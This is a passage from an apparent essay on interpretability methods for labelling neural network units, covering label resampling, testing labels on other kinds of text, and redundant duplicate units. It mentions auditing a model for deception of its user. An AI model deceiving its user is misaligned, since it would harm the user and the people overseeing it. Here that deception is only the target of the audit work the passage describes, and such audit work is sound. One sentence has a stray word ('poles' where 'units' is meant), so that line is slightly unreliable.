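Yan and colleagues also propose resampling the data and labelling the unit again each time. If the best label is "dog" in 62 of 100 samples, "puppy" in 30 and "pet" in 8, the result should include all three labels. The choice between these labels hardly matters, but it would matter if they were "deception", "fiction" and "role-play".

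Neither method shows whether a label holds for a different kind of data. If researchers label a unit using news articles, resampling those articles won't reveal that the unit also responds to computer code. They need to test the label on separate collections of text, including the kind it will later be used to interpret. An auditor looking for deception, for example, needs transcripts in which the model might actually deceive its user.

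### Clear labels and redundant units

A unit can pass all these tests and still be redundant. Suppose twin units have identical activations, responding to the word "blue" whenever it occurs and never otherwise. Any score that compares the label "blue" with their activations will be perfect for both, but it won't show how the output weight is divided between them or whether removing one would change the model's output.

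The units that are easiest to interpret may be especially likely to have near-duplicates. Gurnee and colleagues found that the units that reappear across copies of GPT-2 were unusually easy to interpret and often had similar units within the same network. An audit that finds one main function for each of 90% of poles could therefore find the same function many times.

A reliable catalogue of labels would still make redundancy easier to detect. Testing every pair of units in a large layer is impractical, but an experimenter who wants to know whether the "blue" unit has a backup could start by removing it together with the other units labelled "blue". This would miss a backup that becomes active only when the first unit fails, because a unit that is never active on ordinary text has no activations from which to write a label.
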